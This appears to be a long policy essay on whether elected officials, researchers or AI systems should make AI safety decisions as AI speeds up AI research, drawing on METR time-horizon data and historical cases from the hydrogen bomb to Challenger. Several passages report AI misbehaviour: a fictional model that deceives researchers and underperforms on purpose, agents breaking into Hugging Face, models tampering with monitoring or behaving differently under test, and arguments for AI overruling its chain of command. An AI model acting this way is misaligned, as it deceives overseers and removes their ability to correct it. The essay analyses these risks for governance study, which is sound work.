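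Jay Clayton, who leads the force, has an engineering degree and helped set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice, but spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* profiles the other three leaders. Andrew Ferguson is a lawyer who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the chief technology officer of the department that Anthropic is suing. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders helped fund the campaign against stricter AI rules.

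None of these biographies includes AI research, so the report will depend heavily on the people the four consult. Trump's list of groups to consult, as summarised in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), has consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It doesn't mention independent testers or alignment researchers, though some researchers may be heard as employees of the companies whose models are being discussed.

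## Is there time for political decisions when AI speeds up AI research?

Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on what the federal government should do about AI. By one well-known measure, the length of task that the best AI models can complete has doubled in about the same time. A government that takes months to answer a question may therefore be answering it for models that companies have already replaced. Some people conclude that slow decision-makers should give way to faster ones, first researchers and perhaps later AI systems, regardless of who has the better right to decide.

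### How far AI gets during a review

METR's time horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/d</sup> in t months. The table compares doubling every four months with a hypothetical pace twice as fast.

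| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (the longest federal review before release) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 120 days (the Super Intelligence Force's report) | 2 times | 4 times |
| 18 months (roughly the time from the legislature's vote on New York's RAISE Act to its taking effect) | 23 times | 512 times |
| Two years (a slower statute) | 64 times | 4,096 times |

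If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of a doubling. If it doubles every two months, the review takes up half of one, which is still a short delay. But a statute that takes two years would span six doublings at the slower pace and twelve at the faster. If models can do eight-hour tasks when a legislator starts drafting, then by the time the law takes effect they can do 512-hour tasks (about 13 working weeks) at the slower pace, or 32,768-hour tasks (about 16 years of full-time work) at the faster. The second figure is so large that it is as much a reason to doubt that the trend would hold as to worry about it.

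The time horizon is also a better measure of some kinds of work than others. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes this kind of judgement, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply where nobody can quickly check the answer.

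Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks METR's chart badly exaggerates what AI can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear pass or fail and real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. But Anthropic hasn't published the same detail, so Naam's evidence of slower progress includes little or no data from the company where METR found that progress had sped up.

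The important question for a law is whether models gain a particular ability, such as running a research project unattended, while legislators are still debating the law. Being able to do tasks 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous.

Competition makes even short delays contentious. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* describes a few weeks in autumn when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models. On one combined index of benchmark scores, Google's Neon was one point behind OpenAI's new Astra and four behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2. With rivals this close, a developer that waits 30 days for a review may lose its lead, which helps explain why the industry argued about the length of the federal review.

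### Models that outsiders haven't seen

A review before release may start too late, because a company can put a model to work on its successor as soon as training ends. Officials and other outsiders who study only released models can also misjudge how much time they have. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

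METR also looked for obstacles that might slow progress over the next 12 months and saw no major ones, according to Infobae. It had little confidence in this finding, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, which legislators would want to read when deciding how urgently to act.

Officials currently see only parts of the research inside AI companies, mainly through the risk summaries that California requires and the models that companies show to CAISI and UK AISI. None of this is known to give officials a continuous view of how fast that research is going. The closest thing is a promise by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in September to give independent auditors permanent, employee-level access, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Those auditors would not be government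 officials, but they could warn officials if their terms allowed it.

Washington's reaction to an earlier Mythos model is an example of policymakers paying attention late. Before the model's public release, Dean Ball wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that its hacking ability had made powerful newcomers in the capital take AI's risks seriously within a few weeks. Until then, senior officials had consistently played down the chance of a catastrophe. Ball had long feared that they would panic when they recognized the risks, and regulate more harshly than he thought necessary.

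*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an extreme version of this problem. A company called OpenBrain has an internal model, Agent-4, that makes about a year's worth of progress in AI research every week. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Probes of its internal activity suggest that much of its reasoning concerns deception, and it does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise, as if it had been underperforming on purpose. This evidence is worrying but not conclusive. The government gets involved only after someone leaks the evidence to the press. A joint committee of company leaders and officials then has to decide whether to keep using the model, with a Chinese rival about two months behind.

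The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes to carry on after some quick fixes, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it votes to restrict Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and gets an AI that obeys its overseers, which leaves the committee with extreme power over everyone else. Neither ending is meant as a recommendation. In *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026), Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says staying in control wouldn't be enough because it would mean "the most insane concentration of power in a tiny group of people" in history.

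The story is a useful test of the idea that adding officials to a decision makes it democratic, though it can't establish how likely any of this is. Robert Dahl would probably have called the officials on its committee guardians. They have votes, but they arrive late and depend on the company for evidence, and ordering another month of tests would mean giving up as much progress as used to take four years.

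### Must the people on the spot decide?

The argument for letting alignment researchers make safety decisions starts with emergencies. A researcher who finds a model copying itself out of the laboratory can't wait for permission to stop it. Proponents argue that when AI does most of the research, nearly every decision will be like this, because the evidence will be a few hours old, only a handful of people will be able to interpret it, and there will be a different model to judge the next week. They conclude that a minister who insists on deciding will end up approving what has already happened.

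But the people closest to the research don't always notice quickly what is happening. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected AI to accelerate research substantially, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Alignment researchers also read transcripts at human speed. If AI systems came to do research 50 times as fast as people, researchers would fall behind almost as badly as ministers. If speed were the only criterion, AI systems should then make the decisions instead of either group.

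Legislators can also decide in advance what must happen in an emergency. A law could require a company to suspend a training run whenever a model disables its monitoring, and to keep it suspended until outside testers understand why. The researcher on duty would then act within minutes on a decision that elected officials had made a year earlier. Such rules work only for dangers that somebody foresaw, and a rule about hacking wouldn't help with a model that quietly slants its research results.

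*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the general case for preparing institutions early. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

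Faster technological change is a problem when human thought and parliamentary calendars don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, including people, history would follow the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They want governments to remove the red tape that keeps officials from using advanced AI, build AI tools for decision-making, and spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries. They also want more people to understand the problem before a crisis. They think some measures can't wait, such as an agreement to share power, which they consider feasible only while nobody knows who will have it.

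Governments can act within hours too, as the order against Fable and Mythos showed in June, but that order suggests that other parts of an emergency power are harder than speed. Officials never published their evidence, and the order left American employees free to keep using the models for research. Someone would also have to tell the government about an emergency inside a company, and there may be many emergencies. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that he expects incidents to grow in severity, scale and speed, and that much of "frontier AI governance will be built in a state of crisis" (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). If officials used emergency powers every month, those powers would become the normal way to govern AI, without the hearings and appeals that government usually requires.

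Politicians would have more time if AI development slowed, and people control its speed. Lengthening the doubling time from two months to four would cut the growth during a two-year debate from 4,096-fold to 64-fold, which would help legislators more than any reform of their procedures. The AI company employees who petitioned the US government wanted its help to make this kind of pacing possible. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have since called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

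The timing of a slowdown matters too. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains three lectures from November in which Paul Christiano argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and institutions to slow down when it matters most. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. (He sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but was speaking for himself.) That number deserves the same caution as other estimates of catastrophe, but his point about the order of events doesn't depend on it. In an interview discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano warned that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, someone might steal it, or the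 techniques behind it might leak. Delaying before the system exists avoids that risk.

Kokotajlo would require large companies to move resources from automated AI research to serving customers and to medical research. He expects this to delay China too, because he thinks much of its progress depends on American progress. The US government disagrees. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI wins", and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams. A slowdown is itself a political decision, and an international body could take years to set up. Until then, either companies would have to slow down voluntarily or one government would have to go first.

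### Approving a safety case that an AI wrote

A decision-maker may have enough time to approve a safety case but not to understand it. Engineers used to have to understand their system to write a good safety case, so the document was evidence that they did. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that safety cases are becoming less reliable evidence of understanding, because teams work under more time pressure and AI can produce a coherent argument that no person has thought through.

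One proposal would require whoever approves a system to show that she understands four things: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why she framed the decision as she did. She would have to show that she can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise each of them. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters. A minister asked to let a model run experiments unattended might have to predict what would happen if the monitoring failed for a day, and if she couldn't, an auditor would know that her approval meant little.

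The researchers tried the method on a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. The company planned to take the agent down if it misbehaved. Examining that plan raised awkward questions about how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, how much more capable the agent might become by then, and what the company would do about code already running in robots it had sold. The researchers also tried the method on the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In both cases they worked out what a decision-maker should understand and devised tests for it, but they haven't given the tests to anyone, so their work doesn't show how many ministers or executives approve arguments they don't understand.

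Better AI may make the problem worse. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that human experts score about 65% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the best model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026. An expert who gets about a third of the answers wrong can't do much to check a model that gets about 6% wrong, at least by redoing its work. As people let AI do more of the thinking, they also lose the first-hand knowledge they need to notice its mistakes. This applies as much to alignment researchers who work with AI every day as to politicians.

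### Handing decisions to AI systems

If people can't keep up, they could let AI systems decide. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes two things this might mean. People hand off trust when an AI could betray them successfully and they rely on it not to. They hand off decisions when an AI acts on its own, or when a person formally approves its choices but in practice follows every recommendation. A company that let an AI make thousands of decisions a day but could still switch it off would have handed off decisions without handing off trust.

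The simplest argument for handing decisions to AI is that it may make better ones. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that AI systems will probably make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects, and that people might otherwise permanently lock in this century's moral beliefs. Some defenders add that a government exists to serve its citizens, who would lose nothing if a machine served them better. Others, concerned about coups, argue that once robots replace soldiers, the safest army may be one whose AI would refuse an unconstitutional order from anybody, including the president.

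Ball made the best-known case against this in his Harvard lecture, which he later adapted into an essay. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, where he speaks for himself and not the company, he describes a firm whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and runs factories better than people can. Its owners would have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and if their competitors did the same, people would lose control of the economy without having chosen to. Ball says many in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable rather than good. He concedes that if autonomous companies start to outcompete human-run ones, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

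*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, in the student publication The Harvard Salient, attacks the remedies in Ball's lecture. On its reading, Ball would restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, which would keep humans in control but leave that control with very few people. That is a fair worry, and it also applies to the committee in *AI 2027*.

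Teslo (2026), who had recently moved to San Francisco, reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people building AI there regard rule by a benevolent machine as one of the better outcomes. She asks when most of humanity is supposed to have consented to this, and she doubts that anyone could verify that the machine was benevolent before giving it power.

In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) explains why this differs from delegating to a central bank. A legislature can follow a central bank's reasoning, judge its record and take its powers back, but this assumes that both think in roughly the same way. Rost tests a hypothetical AI authority far more capable than people against six conditions, including accountability and the ability to correct it, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures. The other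 two are more fundamental, because citizens couldn't follow the reasons for the AI's decisions and could never contest them on anything like equal terms. Estlund's objection to rule by experts would therefore apply even more strongly to AI.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that AI systems should follow detailed rules, and that people should write those rules and decide when to change or break them. He accepts the drawback that an AI built to comply with its rules wouldn't overrule its chain of command as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. His proposal also doesn't specify who would write the rules. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #191*, warns that powerful people will press AI companies to slant any system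 that is in charge of something important.

Officials may hand over decisions without meaning to. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on briefings written by an AI. The AI would largely determine what he did, even with the constitution intact. This could begin well before anyone builds a superintelligence, since the AI tools that MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to adopt would write such briefings. Asking two systems from rival developers for separate briefings would help, but less so if both had learnt from much the same data.

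Some people who expect humans to hand decisions over to AI systems still want the handover to be reversible. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might return decisions to people, and that this is likely enough to justify keeping human decision-making institutions in the meantime. Those institutions would need people with experience of making decisions, and a legislature that had approved AI recommendations for ten years would have few members or staff who had ever made such decisions themselves.

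## How have experts and politicians shared decisions about other dangerous technologies?

Elected officials and experts shared decisions about dangerous technologies long before AI. The results depended partly on who had the final word, but also on whether everyone wanted the same thing and whether anyone could tell afterwards if the decision had been right.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and senators wanted to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. The advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949) chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met for two days in October, and none of the eight members present endorsed such an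 effort.

Their technical findings were mixed. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But only a full test could show whether a design worked, and they couldn't tell whether the new bomb would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

The technical findings did not rule out trying to build the hydrogen bomb, and the advisers' case against it was mostly moral. Six members wrote that the bomb had no inherent limit to its power, might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The advisers also made strategic judgements, on which physicists have no special authority. The six thought an American programme would not deter a Soviet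 one, and all eight thought the existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with. A president could therefore accept every technical finding in the report and still decide to build the bomb.

In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949), chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent President Truman the views of its five members, who opposed developing the bomb by three to two. The memorandum acknowledged that the decision was the president's. It listed technical premises separately from general considerations, but one "technical" premise, that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the United States, was partly a guess about a secretive government. The memorandum also warned that a congressional committee was about to act, so Truman had little time if he wanted to lead the public discussion.

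On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work on the weapon would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Formally, he had approved an effort to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes an earlier paper on whether even this effort would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions". The effort probably did. Scientists found a workable design in 1951, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union followed on 22 November 1955, according to JFK+50's *Truman Authorizes H-Bomb* (2020).

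The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the advisers had been basically correct. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Nobody can know whether restraint would have worked. The advisers were too hopeful on at least one point. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a decade, but it took six years.

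In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had advised it against developing the hydrogen bomb. His opposition to the bomb was one of the charges at his hearings. Government employees who test AI models today may wonder what would happen to them if they opposed a model that the president wanted.

The feasibility study has a close parallel in AI, because a company that trains a model to find out how dangerous it is will have built the model by the time it knows. If elected officials want to decide whether a certain kind of model should exist, they have to do so before training starts. Advisers can help them by reporting technical findings separately from moral objections, as the Commission tried to do. Otherwise, an official who rejects the moral objections may ignore the technical findings too. Truman made his decision after the kind of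 secret deliberation that Robert Dahl criticised.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, often *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer genes. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The group admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

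Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. Their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most research go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Precautions would be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more. The riskiest experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, would have to wait.

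The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (with airlocks and showers), and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were not a statute, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

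Scientists had so far regulated themselves, with help from the agency that funded them. Elected officials got involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, held public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up a board to study the question.

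The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In his letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he didn't appoint scientists because the dispute had begun among them, and he thought it would be very hard to find any who had not already made up their minds. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a public health nurse. They could hire scientific consultants and demand reports from the universities. At least one was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, but Cambridge Day reports that none had done biology research.

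The board worked like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It unanimously allowed the research to go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. The most important addition was that every P3 experiment had to use EK2 bacteria. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reported that the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought this stricter than necessary. The board's chairman replied that the requirement added "one more caution" without burdening researchers much. Both Meselson and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, praised the board's work.

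In February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none, with Vellucci in favour. It made the federal guidelines and most of the board's additions binding on everyone in the city, including laboratories with no federal money. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their premises. However, New York's governor vetoed a restrictive bill after biologists lobbied him, and a federal bill failed in a House committee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

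Within a few years scientists concluded that the danger was minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. The case was a success, but a fairly easy one, because the precautions never had to prevent a disaster.

Asilomar also left a lot out. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a non-scientist participant argues that the meeting succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the Cambridge debate ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises Shobita Parthasarathy's criticism that the meeting may have made scientists less able to consider the public's concerns about new technologies. A *Science* article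 excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that this kind of self-regulation eventually made people distrust scientists.

The Cambridge board is good evidence that laypeople can judge a technical dispute if they have time, independent advice and the power to demand documents. A similar board could probably assess a company's request to let a model run experiments unattended. It would do best with concrete questions like those the Cambridge board considered, such as how many bacteria survive outside a laboratory. The Cambridge board took more than four months, though, and its decision applied only within the city.

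Copying Asilomar would be harder. The biologists who paused were mostly academics whose rivals had agreed to wait too, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry yet. AI researchers work for companies that compete for customers and investors, and no public agency pays for most of their work. Access to chips might give a government leverage comparable to funding, but only if it could control who buys them.

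### Drug approval

Since 1962, Congress has required companies by law to show that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it in the United States. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide whether each drug meets that standard. In difficult cases they can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists, which normally meets in public and votes, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

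In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), Daval and colleagues studied 409 meetings of FDA advisory committees between 2010 and 2021. Their main result, as reported in Wonder's *Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA* (2023), was that 88% of the agency's actions matched the committee's vote. The FDA followed positive votes much more often than negative ones, approving 97% of the new drugs that committees supported but turning down only 67% of those they opposed.

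In an earlier study of meetings between 2008 and 2015, the FDA appears more cautious than its advisers. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency was stricter than the committee in 23% of cases where the committee had been favourable, and less strict than advised in 19%. The two studies' results probably differ partly because they count later decisions differently. If the FDA rejects a drug and approves it two years later after seeing more data, a researcher can count that as either a disagreement or an agreement.

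The FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisers doesn't show that it defers to them either, because both see much the same evidence. The agency also chooses which drugs to refer to them, so it can avoid a good deal of public disagreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 and 6% in 2021.

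In 2021 the FDA overruled its advisory committee and approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, had run two large trials. One seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, and the other did not. In November 2020 the agency asked the committee whether the positive trial was good enough to serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain.

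The FDA approved aducanumab the following June by a different route, accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency accepted that as a substitute for evidence that patients did better, without asking the committee whether it should. Three committee members resigned, Medicare restricted payment for the drug, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

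Approvals against a committee's vote are rare. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a study that found only six from 2017 to 2022. The FDA may also have had a defensible reason, since people with a fatal disease and few treatments might accept weaker evidence. Deciding whether to accept it is partly a value judgement about which mistake is worse, and career officials made that judgement, rather than elected officials or the outside experts.

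AI companies rely on substitutes too. A regulator that approved a model for passing safety tests would be assuming that good test scores predict good behaviour in use. Larger trials can eventually check such an assumption about a drug, but it is harder to check for a model that may recognise a test and change its behaviour. The public vote on aducanumab at least made the override visible, so doctors, insurers and members of Congress could ask for an explanation. When the US government suspended Fable 5, outsiders had no such record of what its own testers had advised.

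### Interest rates

Many legislatures have gone further with interest rates and let unelected experts set them. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a reason for doing this that doesn't depend on experts being wiser. They argued that a well-meaning government may be unable to keep its own promises.

Suppose a government promises inflation of 2%, and workers sign wage agreements on that basis. The government can then cut interest rates and let prices rise by 5%. Wages fall relative to prices, so firms hire more people, which is welcome before an election. But workers notice, and next year they ask for raises based on 5% inflation. The country then has higher inflation and no extra jobs, and workers trust the government's next promise less. A central bank that doesn't face elections has less reason to break the promise, so workers are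 more likely to believe it.

The evidence fits this argument, though not as well as economists once thought. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3% a year. In Spain and New Zealand, where governments had far more control, it was about 8%. Independence had no clear effect on growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without harming either.

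The economist Adam Posen objected that countries where the public or the financial sector strongly opposes inflation may create independent central banks and also keep inflation low for other reasons. When Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) accounted for differences such as countries' openness to trade and past inflation, central bank independence no longer explained much of the variation in inflation. Independence may well help, but a legislature can't expect to get low inflation just by changing the law.

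Legislatures can let central banks set interest rates without losing control, largely because inflation is a single number that statisticians publish every month. In Britain the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor has to write a public letter explaining why. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%. Voters could see that the Bank had missed its target without understanding its economic models, and Liz Truss had already promised to review the Bank's mandate while campaigning to become prime minister. Inflation was back at 2% by May 2024, but that didn't restore what people had lost.

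Central bankers still make some value judgements, since high interest rates help savers and hurt people with mortgages. They make more of these judgements when the law gives them several aims. Congress requires the US Federal Reserve to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, so when the two conflict, the Fed has to decide how many jobs to risk for lower inflation. A regulator told to keep AI safe, protect innovation and stay ahead of China would have even more freedom to choose between its aims, and its critics would find it harder to show that it had failed.

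The problem of broken promises carries over to AI very well. A company that has promised to stop training at a dangerous threshold finds, when the model arrives, that stopping is expensive and competitors are close behind, as Anthropic did before it dropped its pledge. An outside body that had nothing to gain from the next model would find the promise easier to keep. But no statistical office publishes a monthly figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so neither legislators nor voters could check the body's work in the way they check a central bank's. (Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has turned this kind of concern into tests for when a legislature should delegate.)

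### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about the seals for months. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, wrote in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives.

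On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because freezing weather was forecast. Cold makes rubber stiff, and they didn't want to launch with the rubber seals below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without a vote from the engineers. The NASA managers who had heard the engineers' concerns didn't report them to the senior officials who made the final decision.

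No elected official took part in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The experts who understood the seals best did not make the decision either. Managers made it, and most of them had been engineers themselves. They had schedules to keep, and Thiokol depended on NASA for a very large contract. An alignment researcher at an AI company is in a similar position to the seal experts when she objects to a training run and an executive overrules her.

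Managers had also reversed the burden of proof. Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the accident that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to show that it was unsafe. Their evidence was too weak for that because they concentrated on flights with damaged seals, some of which had been in warm weather. Including the flights without damage would have made the link between cold and damage much clearer, since all four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with about 15% of the warmer ones.

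Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers as well as managers had gradually got used to damaged seals. They had seen the damage on earlier flights and decided each time that it was acceptable. Giving the engineers a veto that night would probably have saved Challenger, but it wouldn't have corrected a standard that they had helped to loosen. AI researchers who see a model tamper with its monitoring every few weeks may get used to that too.

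Under Anthropic's policy, written objections reach the decision-makers, which addresses one of NASA's failures. The policy doesn't settle who has the burden of proof when decision-makers and objectors disagree.

### What AI safety has in common with these cases

In these five cases, elected officials kept control most easily where everyone agreed on the aim and could see whether the experts had achieved it. But five cases can't prove which conditions make it safe to hand a decision to experts, especially as they differ in so many other ways.

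| | Agreed aim | Measurable result | Reversible error | Independent funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | No | Only by building and testing it | No | No, the government paid for the advice |
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly, once the question was safety | Partly, through tests of containment | Uncertain at the time | Partly, through public research grants |
| Drug approval | Mostly | Usually, in trials | Often, by withdrawing the drug | Partly, as company fees pay nearly half the FDA's budget |
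| Interest rates | Yes, where there is one target | Yes, every month | Usually, at a cost | Yes, central banks earn their own income |
| Challenger | In theory, but schedules competed with safety | Partly, from seals on earlier flights | No | No, the contractor depended on NASA |
| AI safety | Only for the worst outcomes | For some narrow questions | Sometimes | For a few small bodies |

Nearly everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about how much progress to give up for a small reduction in the risk. In that respect, decisions about AI safety are more like those about the hydrogen bomb than those about inflation. People agree more easily on narrower aims, such as preventing a model from escaping its developer's control or from helping someone make a biological weapon.

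Narrow aims are also easier to measure. Testers can count how often attackers get past a safeguard or how often a model tampers with its monitoring. If a company claims that its monitor catches 99% of attempts, an outside team can test the claim. But a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the chance of one was 0.1% or 5%, so nobody can check those estimates in the same way. An expert body with power over decisions about catastrophic risk could be badly wrong for years before anyone noticed.

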